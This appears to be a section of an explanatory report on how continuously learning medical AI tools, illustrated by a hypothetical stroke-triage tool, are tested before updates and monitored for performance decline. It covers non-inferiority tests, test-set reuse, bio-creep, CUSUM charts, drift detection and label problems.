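As with the old scanner described earlier, a tool's overall performance can hold steady while it gets worse for a small group. The stroke tool could still find 46 of 50 occlusions, the same number as at approval, but only seven of the ten in patients over 85.

A limit on the gap between groups can be too loose to help. In the sepsis demonstration by Afdideh and colleagues, sensitivity differed by up to 0.12 between age groups or sexes without breaching any of their fairness thresholds. For the stroke tool, a gap of that size could mean a sensitivity of 92% in one group and 80% in another.

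Sites also need their own floors because the harm of a miss varies between them. A floor of 85% may be reasonable at a large stroke centre where a neuroradiologist is always on duty, but too low at a small hospital that sends its night scans elsewhere.

Finding enough cases is difficult. Testing ten subgroups with 200 occlusions each would require 2,000 occlusions. Even then, a tool with 92% sensitivity in every group would pass all ten tests only about 14% of the time. A manufacturer could reasonably apply the strict rule to a few large groups that clinicians have chosen in advance, and a looser rule to the rest, such as requiring only that the estimated sensitivity be above the floor. The manufacturer should say which groups get the weaker protection.

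### What each update has to pass

Before an update reaches patients, the manufacturer can run it in shadow mode, where it analyzes live scans but its alerts are hidden from clinicians. This shows whether the new version can read images from every scanner, how often it would raise an alert, and where it disagrees with the version in use. Radiologists read the scans anyway, so producing the reference labels takes relatively little extra work. But 1,000 scans yield only about 50 occlusions, too few to establish sensitivity, and the test can't show how specialists would respond to alerts they never see.

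Measuring accuracy requires a protected test set, a collection of labelled cases that the developer never uses to train or adjust the model. Afdideh and colleagues test every version of the model on one fixed set reserved for this purpose. Ideally, someone other than the developer holds the cases and runs the test.

The update then has to pass a non-inferiority test. Most statistical tests start from the assumption that two things are equal and look for evidence of a difference. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptably worse. If S is sensitivity and m is the margin, the assumption to disprove is

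S(new) ≤ S(approved) − m

Suppose both versions of the stroke tool read the same 400 scans with an occlusion. The approved version finds 368 (92%) and the update finds 364 (91%). They disagree on 24 scans, of which the approved version alone finds 14 and the update alone finds 10. The difference is −1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.4 to +1.4. This difference is not statistically significant, which a manufacturer might present as proof that nothing has changed. But the update fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of three points, because the true loss could be as large as 3.4 points. If each version had instead been tested on a different group of 400 patients, the interval would be about 60% wider.

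*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; later published in *Biometrics*) calls an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every chosen measure and better on at least one, so passing on sensitivity alone isn't enough. Feng and colleagues require an improvement because companies have sometimes changed products mainly to make them harder for competitors to match, to extend a patent or to sell something as new.

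The last check repeats the comparison within subgroups and on older cases. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper on evaluating adaptive devices, uses "retention" to mean a model's performance on earlier data sets. Low retention may be a concern if those data sets represent part of the population the device is now meant for. Low retention on images from an old scanner does no harm if the hospital no longer uses that scanner.

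### How a test set wears out

Good test cases are expensive, so manufacturers are tempted to reuse them for every update. The developer learns something about those particular patients from each result, even if it is only "approved" or "not approved". A developer who keeps the changes that pass and drops those that fail gradually fits the model to the test set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting, and warns that once information from a test set has leaked to the modeller, it can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense.

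Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a bad case in which the initial model was already the best possible, so any change could only make it worse. A simulated developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. Each change slightly altered the weight of one irrelevant variable, and whenever a change passed, the developer moved that weight further in the same direction. Each test had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a change. The developer got at least one inferior version approved in 75% of 400 runs. By the end, the tests indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025.

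New test cases for every update would solve the problem, at a price. A formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of cases needed for T updates, each with its own test set, as

T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest error allowed in any estimate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. To measure the stroke tool's sensitivity to within five points, with a 5% chance of error, one test needs about 740 occlusions. Ten updates need about 12,000, which would take 240,000 consecutive scans. The formula covers the worst case and is more cautious than the intervals above, but even a tenth of that number would be a burden.

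Feng and colleagues suggest ways to reuse one test set more safely. The developer learns only whether an update passed, and each test gets a stricter threshold. The simplest correction is severe because it has to allow for every path the developer might have taken. With 15 updates there are 32,767 possible tests, which must share a total error allowance of perhaps 10%. Their own methods pass the unused allowance of a successful test on to later ones, and take into account that successive versions usually resemble each other. With the most effective one, the developer also writes down in advance how it would normally update the model. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible updates, most of them beneficial, an average of two updates passed with the simplest correction and 5.5 with this method, and the final AUROC was 0.75 and 0.80 respectively. On intensive-care data, where the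 task was to predict low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, the methods ranked the same but differed less.

Real developers may do less damage than the simulated one, who was trying to cheat. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites work by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections whose original test sets researchers had reused for years. Models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, so there was little sign of overfitting from reuse. This is more reassuring for comparing versions than for checking a fixed floor, because the models generally scored lower on the new images. A tool could still score higher than its predecessor on new patients while both were below 85%. The original test sets also had thousands of images, while many medical tests have only a few hundred cases.

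A test set becomes less reliable as a manufacturer reuses it to check updates. The manufacturer can slow this by adding recent cases from shadow mode, keeping a second set sealed for occasional checks, and recording how many times it has used each set.

### Bio-creep: small losses that add up

Small losses can add up if a company compares each update only with the version before it. Suppose the stroke tool's rule allows each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last. If every update loses that full point, sensitivity falls from 92% to 85% after seven updates and to 84%, below the floor, after eight. Each update adds only half a missed occlusion per 1,000 scans, but eight updates double the misses from four to eight.

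Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug has to be non-inferior only to the latest one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon argue that software faces a greater risk because a company can change it so easily. They simulated several policies for approving updates automatically, with a margin of five points for both sensitivity and specificity.

In one simulation, each version the manufacturer proposed was 2.5 points worse than the previous one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures switched places with each update. Each update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between declining and improving every ten rounds.

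| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, alternating quality |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| The same, but improvements add to the budget | 0.777 | 0.799 |

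Comparing each update with the latest version let about nine bad updates through in the first simulation, and specificity fell as far as sensitivity did. Comparing with the first version prevented that decline. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer might defend this policy because the law only requires a device to be better than care without it. But the policy allows a model that has improved to lose the improvement, as happened in the second simulation.

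The last two policies did well in both. They test a new version against every approved one, from the oldest to the newest, and stop at the first failure. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, set here at 0.2 in 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. In the final policy, the manufacturer can also add to the budget by showing that a version is clearly better than an earlier benchmark.

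This caution cost little when the model was learning from a growing data set. Sensitivity reached about 0.95 under all the policies that allowed updates, compared with 0.57 for the version that never changed. When each proposed version was a large improvement, the stricter policies took longer to approve it, and average sensitivity over the run was about 0.76 instead of 0.77. (The text of the paper reports a 4% gap between the final models, but its table shows them as equal.)

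The results depend on a fairly stable clinical setting. When the researchers made the old and new versions alternate in performing better, the budget policy finished with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the first version left unchanged. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, which matters because a changing population is often the reason for updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

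Afdideh and colleagues found a similar gradual decline with real brain scans. Their model outlined tumours and was scored on how well its outline overlapped with an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.742 after the seventh retraining, and the next five versions scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. Each new version had to match the last release, so the software rejected all five. When the researchers raised the permitted loss to about 0.019, the first of the five passed and became the new reference, and the other four then passed in turn. The total loss was 0.044, more than twice the permitted loss, but the last version was still above the floor of 0.676.

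However, some of the rejections may have been wrong. While the model's score fell on the fixed test set, which reflected the old mixture of cases, its score on newly arriving scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931 by the eleventh retraining. Whether to release the updated model therefore depends on which patients the hospital expects to see.

For the stroke tool, a floor for the confidence bound would probably stop the creep well before the eighth update. In a test with 200 occlusions, a version that had fallen to 88% after four updates would pass only about 16% of the time. It would usually pass if the floor applied only to the estimate.

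### Online recalibration with a guarantee

Another way to limit the damage is to let the device learn very little. In recalibration, the original model stays locked and a small formula adjusts its output:

log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(old risk)

With a = 0 and b = 1, the predictions don't change. If the model has been overestimating risk, learning might move a to −0.5, which would lower a predicted risk of 20% to 13%. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that recalibration leaves the order of patients unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. Sensitivity may still change, because if the alert threshold stays at 15%, the patient in this example no longer triggers an alert. Even a recalibrated device therefore needs to be checked against its performance floor.

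*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) develops two methods that adjust such a formula as labelled cases arrive. Both start close to the original model and move away from it only as evidence accumulates. One assumes that the best adjustment is fixed, while the other allows it to change over time.

Their guarantee limits the average loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted risk gets further from the actual outcome. However the data shift, the average loss over the whole period cannot exceed that of the locked model by more than a margin chosen in advance, such as 5% of the locked model's initial loss. For the simpler method, the bound on the excess shrinks roughly as (d/T) × log(1 + T/d), where d is the number of adjustable parameters and T is the number of cases. With two parameters, this expression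 is about 0.02 after 500 cases and 0.003 after 5,000. With 100 parameters, it is still 0.36 after 500 cases. The guarantee is therefore useful for a small formula but of very little use for a neural network that changes all its weights.

The researchers replayed 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco from 2012 to 2020, using a model that predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease. Calibration error, for which zero is ideal, was 1.53 for the locked model, 0.69 with the simpler method and 0.45 with the other. AUROC hardly changed, as expected. When the methods could combine the locked model with a second model, which the researchers refitted regularly on all earlier data, AUROC rose from 0.904 to about 0.925. The refitted model alone had an equally good AUROC, but it was less well calibrated and had no guarantee.

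Average performance can be acceptable even when some patients get poor predictions. In simulations, both methods sometimes did worse than the locked model for a while, either because they had few cases at the start or because the refitted model had suddenly deteriorated. They later recovered, as guaranteed, but patients in the meantime got the worse predictions. The guarantee also doesn't cover subgroups unless each has its own copy of the method. When the formula accounted for two simulated subgroups, calibration generally improved for the smaller one and got slightly worse for the larger. The method also needs correct outcomes, so treatment that prevents the predicted event can still cause errors.

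This is probably the best-justified form of continuous learning for a risk score, but its guarantee does not set a minimum level of performance. A stroke tool could meet the guarantee over a year and still perform below 85% for several weeks.

### A 5% rule tested on kidney images

In *Robust by Design* (2026), Daouk, Becker and colleagues built a limit into the learning process. Their model is designed to detect proliferative changes, a form of damage that affects the choice of treatment, in images of glomeruli (the kidney's tiny filters) from patients with lupus. The data set had 9,674 images labelled by an expert, and the researchers set aside 13.5% of them for testing.

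The model may learn from a new image only if the image resembles the training images and the model's prediction for it has low uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, the researchers run the image 50 times through each of five networks, switching off random parts of the network each time, and calculate how uncertain the averaged prediction is. If the image passes, they add it to the training data, retrain the model, and test it again. They accept the new version only if AUROC, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity have each fallen by no more than 5%, and the uncertainty threshold has risen by no more than 5%.

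The researchers tried this with five images, adding one at a time to the original training data, and all five retrained versions passed. AUROC rose by about 0.2% and accuracy stayed at 89%, and the researchers conclude that the method prevents performance from deteriorating. But sensitivity fell in all five versions, by 2.5% to 4.4%. Judging from the reported percentages, the original model found about 161 of the 257 proliferative images in the test set, and the retrained versions found 154 to 157. This loss didn't show up in overall accuracy because specificity rose slightly and most images are not proliferative.

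One extra image among more than 8,000 is unlikely to have caused this. Neural networks vary somewhat from one training run to the next, and if the original came from an unusually good run, every later version would look worse. Retraining several times without adding an image would have shown how much variation to expect, but the researchers don't report doing this. With 257 proliferative images, the 95% interval around the measured sensitivity is about six points either way. The rule allowed a fall of only about three points, so the test was too small to enforce it reliably.

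The new images also entered the training data with the model's own answers as labels. A model that misses more than a third of proliferative images may be wrong about some of them with high confidence, and would then learn from its own mistakes. The similarity check excludes unusual images, which a model would need to adapt to a new scanner or patient group. Daouk and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest human review for such cases. They also used the same test set to choose the uncertainty threshold and to judge the result, so the test set influenced what the model learned and began to lose its value as an independent test from the first update.

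No version in the experiment built on another, so it does not show whether losses would accumulate. That would depend on which results the 5% limit is measured against. Daouk and colleagues calculated each change from the original results. If they kept doing so, sensitivity could never fall by more than 5% in total, apart from measurement error. If each accepted version became the new reference, the permitted losses would compound, and ten updates could take sensitivity from 63% to 37%.

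For the stroke tool, a 5% relative fall would lower sensitivity from 92% to 87.4% and raise the number of missed occlusions per 1,000 scans from 4 to 6.3. A second 5% relative fall would lower sensitivity to 83%, which is below the floor, even though both updates had passed the test.

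## Detecting a fall in performance

A version that passes every test before release can still get worse in use, because patients, scanners and treatments change. Detection methods differ mainly in whether they need reference labels. A hospital can use labels to measure a fall in performance directly, but only after collecting enough cases. Methods that don't need labels can look for warning signs the same day, though those signs may have little to do with performance.

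The stroke-triage tool has an approved sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity floor of 85%. Suppose a hospital uses it on 20 scans a day. Since 5% of scans show an occlusion, the hospital sees one occlusion a day on average.

### Measuring sensitivity again

The most direct method is to collect labelled cases and recalculate sensitivity. The hospital first has to decide how often it will tolerate a false alarm when sensitivity is still 92%, and how often it wants to catch a fall to 85%. With the conventional choices of 5% and 80%, the number of occlusions it needs is approximately

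((1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.92 − 0.85))² ≈ 114

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detecting the fall. Collecting 114 occlusions takes about 2,280 scans, or 114 days. The hospital would raise an alarm if the tool had missed 14 or more of them. A tool whose sensitivity had fallen to 85% would have missed about 17 instead of 9, and one time in five the test would still not detect the fall.

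The wait is long because occlusions are rare. If specificity fell by the same seven points, from 90% to 83%, the hospital would need about 134 scans without an occlusion to detect the drop, which it collects in a week. The wait is longer for small groups. If patients over 85 have a fifth of the occlusions, checking their sensitivity the same way takes 570 days.

Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm, because each test can give one. A hospital that ran a separate test at the 5% significance level on each month's data would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the AI's performance hadn't changed.

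### Control charts and the CUSUM

Factories have long faced the same problem and use control charts to address it. A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that show its normal range. Hospitals already use these charts to monitor other kinds of care. In their paper on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues recommend them for AI because they separate the ordinary variation that any model has from variation with a new cause.

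The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, judges each period separately. In a month with 30 occlusions, a tool that detects 92% of them misses 2.4 on average. A common limit is three standard deviations above the expected number, which here means an alarm at seven misses. False alarms then occur about once every ten years. But a tool that detects only 85% misses 4.5 a month on average and reaches seven in about 15% of months, so the alarm takes more than six months on average to go off. The chart is better at catching sudden, large failures.

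A small but lasting fall shows up sooner if the chart carries evidence over from one case to the next. An exponentially weighted moving average does this by giving recent cases more weight than old ones. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for this case)

The points for each result depend on how much likelier that result is at 85% sensitivity than at 92%. A miss is 0.15/0.08 times as likely, so it adds ln(0.15/0.08), or about 0.63. A hit is slightly less likely, so it changes the score by ln(0.85/0.92), or about −0.08. It takes eight hits to cancel one miss. Because the score cannot go below zero, a long run of good results cannot lower it enough to hide a later fall in sensitivity.

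The hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, five misses in a row are enough, and so are eight misses among 33 occlusions if the score never returns to zero in between. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real fall in performance.

| Alarm threshold | Average time to a false alarm at 92% | Average delay after a fall to 85% | Extra occlusions missed before the alarm |
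|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 290 occlusions (about 10 months) | 51 occlusions (51 days) | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 occlusions (nearly 3 years) | 86 occlusions (86 days) | 6 |
| 4 | 2,900 occlusions (8 years) | 122 occlusions (122 days) | 9 |

These delays assume that the score was zero when sensitivity fell. A larger fall is quicker to detect. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the chart with a threshold of 3 would raise an alarm after about 24 occlusions.

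The table gives false-alarm rates as the average time to a false alarm, but other sources give the chance of at least one in a fixed period. The chart that averages nearly three years to a false alarm still has roughly a 30% chance of one in any given year. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a method that controls the average time to a false alarm for software that produces text, where the monitor also has to learn from the data what kind of change to look for.

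A CUSUM can also give a false alarm because its starting point is wrong. If the tool's sensitivity at this hospital was 89% from the first day, the chart with a threshold of 3 would probably raise an alarm within a year, even though performance had not fallen. Hospitals have to estimate the starting performance, whereas factories often know it exactly. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues developed a CUSUM that allows for this uncertainty, but in their simulations it still gave too many false alarms when the initial set of cases was small.

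Monitoring can detect a problem much sooner in some models because each case shows how large the error was, not only whether the prediction was right. The quality-improvement paper simulates a model that predicts blood pressure, so each patient's error is measured in millimetres of mercury. The relationship between the inputs and blood pressure changed at patient 30, and the CUSUM raised an alarm at patient 35. However, the simulated change was fairly large, and the outcome was known for every patient.

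### Looking for changed inputs

A hospital without labels can still test for data drift by comparing recent scans with older ones. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven statistical tests for this. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, examines a single input, such as patient age. For every age, it compares the share of earlier patients at or below that age with the same share of recent patients, then takes the largest gap between the two. With 500 patients in each group, a gap of about nine percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level.

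A CT scan has too many pixels to test one by one. Software usually condenses each image into a shorter list of numbers, then measures how far the lists from new scans are from those of old scans, for example with the maximum mean discrepancy. Dolin and colleagues warn that these tests become less able to detect a change as the number of input variables grows, so they need more scans to detect the same change.

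An input test can detect a new scanner setting within weeks, long before the hospital has seen 114 occlusions. But it cannot detect pure concept drift, because the inputs by definition stay the same. For example, stroke physicians might start treating blockages in smaller arteries and want alerts for those too. The scans would look the same, but the tool would miss more of the blockages physicians now need it to find.

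False alarms are the other weakness. Testing 50 inputs every week at the 5% level produces two or three false alarms a week on average, unless the hospital corrects for the number of tests. With 50,000 patients in each group, a gap of less than one percentage point becomes statistically significant, though it would rarely matter in practice. A real change may also affect an input that the model barely uses. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a laboratory value that set off an alarm of this kind at Israel's Clalit Health Services.

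The size of a change in a model's input data is a poor guide to how much its performance has fallen. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi, 2021) found that common measures of distance between old and new data did not reliably predict how much accuracy a model had lost. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore calls a shift harmful if it raises the model's expected loss, a measure of its errors, too far above the original level.

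### Looking for changed outputs and uncertainty

The tool's own outputs are even easier to collect. A hospital could count alerts, but the count changes very little when sensitivity falls. At approval, the stroke tool flags 141 of every 1,000 scans, 46 with an occlusion and 95 without. If its sensitivity falls to 85%, it flags 137.5. To tell these two alert rates apart with the same error rates as before, the hospital would need about 61,000 scans, which would take more than eight years to collect.

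The number of alerts does change with prevalence. If ambulances began bringing more stroke patients to this hospital and the share of scans with an occlusion rose from 5% to 7%, the tool would flag about 157 scans per 1,000. Monitoring the alert rate would detect this increase much sooner than a dangerous fall in sensitivity, even though the tool would be working as well as ever.

Another option is to monitor the model's uncertainty. Guan and colleagues suggest tracking entropy, which is highest when the model gives a risk of 50% and zero when it is certain. Entropy may rise because a new scanner produces blurred images, or because the hospital is seeing harder cases that the model still classifies correctly. Tracking entropy also misses errors that the model makes with confidence.

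Disagreement between models can also be a sign that performance has fallen. If several models fit the old data equally well but start giving different answers for new patients, the old data are no longer a good guide to those patients. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method based on this idea. D3M is meant to ignore changes in the data that don't harm performance. The paper proves that it can detect deterioration, but only under certain assumptions about how the data change. Comparing models can miss a mistake they have all learned, because they will still agree with each other.

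All these signals can miss the same fall in performance. In one simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a model's positive predictive value fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors reliably detected the drop.

### Estimating performance from the model's own confidence

If predicted risks are well calibrated, they can be used in place of labels to estimate sensitivity, so nobody has to read the scans. The sum of the risks for the flagged scans is the expected number of occlusions among them, and the same is true of the unflagged scans. If these sums are 46 and 4 per 1,000 scans, the estimated sensitivity is 46/50, or 92%.

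The method works only while the model's predicted risks are accurate. Suppose an update to the CT machine hides some occlusions, so the model gives those scans the same low risks as healthy ones. The tool now misses 7.5 occlusions per 1,000 scans, but the risks of the unflagged scans still add up to about 4. If the risks of the flagged scans add up to 42.5, the estimated sensitivity is 42.5/46.5, or 91%, but the true sensitivity is 85%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which is not about medicine, describes the same circularity in a widely used open-source method. Concept drift damages calibration, so the estimate becomes least reliable when the hospital most needs it to detect a fall in performance.

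Performance is also harder to estimate when the condition is rare. For the stroke tool, an estimate of overall accuracy would be of little use, because a fall in sensitivity from 92% to 85% lowers accuracy only from 90.1% to 89.8%. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022) shows that neural networks' confidence scores are also biased towards the more common answer, which for this tool is "no occlusion". MOVAL, a tool for medical images described in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), therefore calibrates confidence separately for each class. It reduced the error in estimated classification accuracy by 36.4% compared with existing methods. But its developers designed it mainly for changes in how scanners produce images, so its results may not hold when medical practice changes.

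Label-free methods are most useful for deciding when and where to collect labels. The lack of an alarm from a label-free monitor is weak evidence that the stroke tool is still above 85%.

### Labels that arrive late or contain mistakes

The sample-size and CUSUM calculations assumed that each case got a correct label the same day. This is nearly realistic for the stroke tool, because a radiologist reads every scan. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, each label takes a month to arrive, which adds a month to the delay in the table.

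*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also tests how delayed labels affect detection. With 300 patients a day and immediate labels, an alarm for a fall of more than 5% in positive predictive value sounded soon after the deterioration began. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm was delayed by a corresponding amount. With delays of months or years, which the paper describes as realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm did not sound before the simulation ended.

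One remedy is to monitor an earlier outcome. The quality-improvement paper suggests checking early how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival at five days. This check would miss a problem that affects only later deaths, but a false alarm would lead to little more than an investigation.

For imaging tools, the hospital could ask radiologists to mark each AI result as right or wrong. According to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), radiologists often resist this and many do not comply. Hospitals can instead have a language model extract the diagnosis from the radiologist's final report and use it as the label against which the AI result is checked. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that compares such labels with a model's predictions across several facilities and lets staff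 at each one inspect the disagreements.

Even a small error rate in these labels can make the stroke tool's performance appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose the language model reads the reports of all 50 occlusions correctly but wrongly records an occlusion in 1% of the other 950 scans. That adds 9.5 false occlusions, of which the tool flags only about one. Its measured sensitivity then falls from 92% to 79%, well below the floor.

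The automated judge that labels cases can also change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly running the judge on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled. If its answers on those cases change, the judge has changed. Clinicians should also review new cases, because a fixed set cannot show whether the judge is accurate for current patients.

### Cases nobody checks

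A more serious gap, described earlier, arises because staff check flagged cases more thoroughly than the rest. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 85%, and clinicians later find only half of the 15 occlusions that the tool misses in every 100. The hospital's records then show 92.5 occlusions, of which the tool flagged 85. Measured sensitivity is 92%, the same as at approval, so no control chart that uses these records will raise an alarm.

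The problem is greatest for an autonomous system, because no radiologist reads the scans it clears. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider software that would report chest X-rays as normal on its own. UK rules currently prohibit this because a human has to sign off each report, but one product already has the European CE mark. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals would lose their usual discrepancy audits, which depend on radiologists' reports. Incident reports would not make up for the lost audits, because staff report few problems with medical devices. The paper proposes that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software has called normal.

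Random selection gives every missed case a chance of being found, but the sample has to be large. If the stroke tool worked autonomously at 92% sensitivity, it would leave 859 of every 1,000 scans unflagged, and 4 of those would contain occlusions. At 85% sensitivity, it would leave about 862 unflagged, and 7.5 would contain occlusions. Telling these two sensitivities apart, with the same error rates as before, requires reading about 2,200 unflagged scans. The hospital in the example has about 17 a day, so the audit would take about three and a half years if radiologists read a tenth of them and just over four months if they read them all. Reading them all would mean that the tool saved radiologists no reading.

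Audits can do better by concentrating on the cases most likely to be wrong. Radiologists might read every scan that fell just short of the alert threshold and 10% of the others, and count each missed occlusion in the second group as ten. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop a general version of this. For each case, the estimate uses

prediction + (label − prediction) × (1 if checked, otherwise 0) / (probability of checking)

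and then averages the results. Unchecked cases contribute only the model's prediction, while checked cases correct its errors on behalf of similar cases that nobody checked. Every case must have some chance of selection, or errors in the excluded group will stay hidden. Brawand and colleagues also choose which of several models to consult for each patient. When that choice mattered, their confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those of a similar method with one model, which is worth about 1.2 to 2.8 times as many labels. The method needs a fully labelled set of cases at the start.

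### Outcomes that treatment has changed

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead when a model predicts future events. In the earlier example of 160 ward patients, successful treatment made correct predictions look wrong. A CUSUM that used those outcomes would soon raise a false alarm. If clinicians treat the sicker patients among those the model rates as low risk, those patients' outcomes may make the model look better than it is.

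A hospital could remove the bias by hiding the predictions for randomly chosen patients, but those patients might come to harm that an alert would have prevented. It could instead correct for treatment statistically, giving each patient a weight of one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. If only 2% of high-risk patients go untreated, each of them gets a weight of 50, so a few unusual patients can dominate the result. The method fails if every high-risk patient is treated, which becomes more likely as the model improves because clinicians have more reason to follow it.

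Feng and colleagues examined a simpler approach in their 2022 study, which is to monitor only untreated patients. Their method compares patients with the same predicted risk, for example by checking whether 30% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% still have the event. This is valid under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk, and the same values of any other recorded factors the method uses, clinicians do not choose the sicker ones for treatment.
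- Clinicians do choose the sicker ones, but the resulting bias stays the same over time, so a change in the model's performance still shows.

Neither condition is easy to verify. In the worst simulated case, clinicians changed their treatment habits just as the patients' risks changed, and the chance of detecting the problem dropped by 30%. Detection also took much longer when clinicians trusted the model enough to treat almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and the risks had changed most among high-risk patients, because nearly all the patients who would have revealed the problem had been treated.

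In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of monitoring a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. They assumed that clinicians could book a follow-up appointment within five days for patients at high risk. They simulated a change in risk at patient 500 in 12 settings and limited the chance of a false alarm to 10% over 4,000 patients.

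Monitoring that ignored treatment detected the change fastest when the risk changed for all patients, but was among the slowest in other settings. It was fastest partly because measured positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians started using the model. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, one consistently detected the change best. It checked whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, such as a prediction of 80% when the true risk was 70%. Randomising the follow-up appointments sped up detection only when the change affected patients who had an appointment.

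These results favour monitoring calibration within groups, which needs neither randomly assigned treatment nor large weights. But an alarm is hard to relate to a performance floor. It may come from one small group or from a model that was poorly calibrated to begin with, and the hospital cannot tell from the alarm alone whether sensitivity is below 85%.

### When the model changes during the measurement

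Continuous learning makes a fall harder to detect, because the tool keeps changing while the hospital measures it. If the stroke tool updates itself every week, it goes through 16 versions in the 114 days needed to detect a fall, and each version is tested on only about seven occlusions. Suppose the first 12 versions have a sensitivity of 92% and the last four only 80%. The average over the period is 89%, so the test would probably raise no alarm, even though the version now in use is below the floor.

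A CUSUM works better because recent misses can raise its score regardless of earlier results. But it does not identify which version is at fault, and good results from several versions can offset a bad version's misses. Restarting the chart at each update would make it almost useless, because with seven occlusions a week and a threshold of 3, the alarm would sound only if the tool missed at least five of the seven. The chart should also keep comparing performance with that of the approved version, since resetting the standard to each new version would allow the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues found in their study of bio-creep.

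Labelled cases also have to be divided between monitoring and learning. The 2022 study of treated outcomes shows that the statistical guarantee fails if the same outcomes are used both to update the model and to test it. In a replay of old surgical records, the researchers used 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. With that split, the stroke tool would need 190 days instead of 114 to collect the occlusions needed for monitoring.

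Retraining can repair the model before the monitor detects a problem. In the same study's simulations, retraining after a large shift delayed the median alarm by 80 patients, because the model only partly recovered. After a small shift, the alarm sounded in fewer than half of the runs, since retraining often restored calibration first. In those runs the lack of an alarm may be a good sign, although some patients will have received poor predictions before the model recovered.

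Retraining can also cause alarms when nothing in the clinic has changed. When the target false-alarm rate was 10%, a continually retrained logistic regression stayed close to it. A more complex model made of many decision trees raised alarms in 19% of runs, because some of its updates were less well calibrated than others. These were arguably not false alarms, since the model's predictions were changing. All of this evidence comes from simulations and the replay, not from a device that learned continuously in clinical use.

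### How far valid statistics can help

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should use tests with stated error rates instead of occasional manual checks. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose testing first for a change in the data, then for a fall in performance, and finally identifying the patients affected by the fall. They describe two tests for performance, one that raises an alarm if there is convincing evidence that performance is below a fixed minimum, and another that does so if it has fallen by more than a permitted margin.

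They are right that a hospital should know its error rates. Without the calculation at the start of this section, a manager might see that the tool detected 18 of 20 occlusions and conclude that it was working well. But a valid test can still be too slow to protect patients, as the stroke tool's numbers show.

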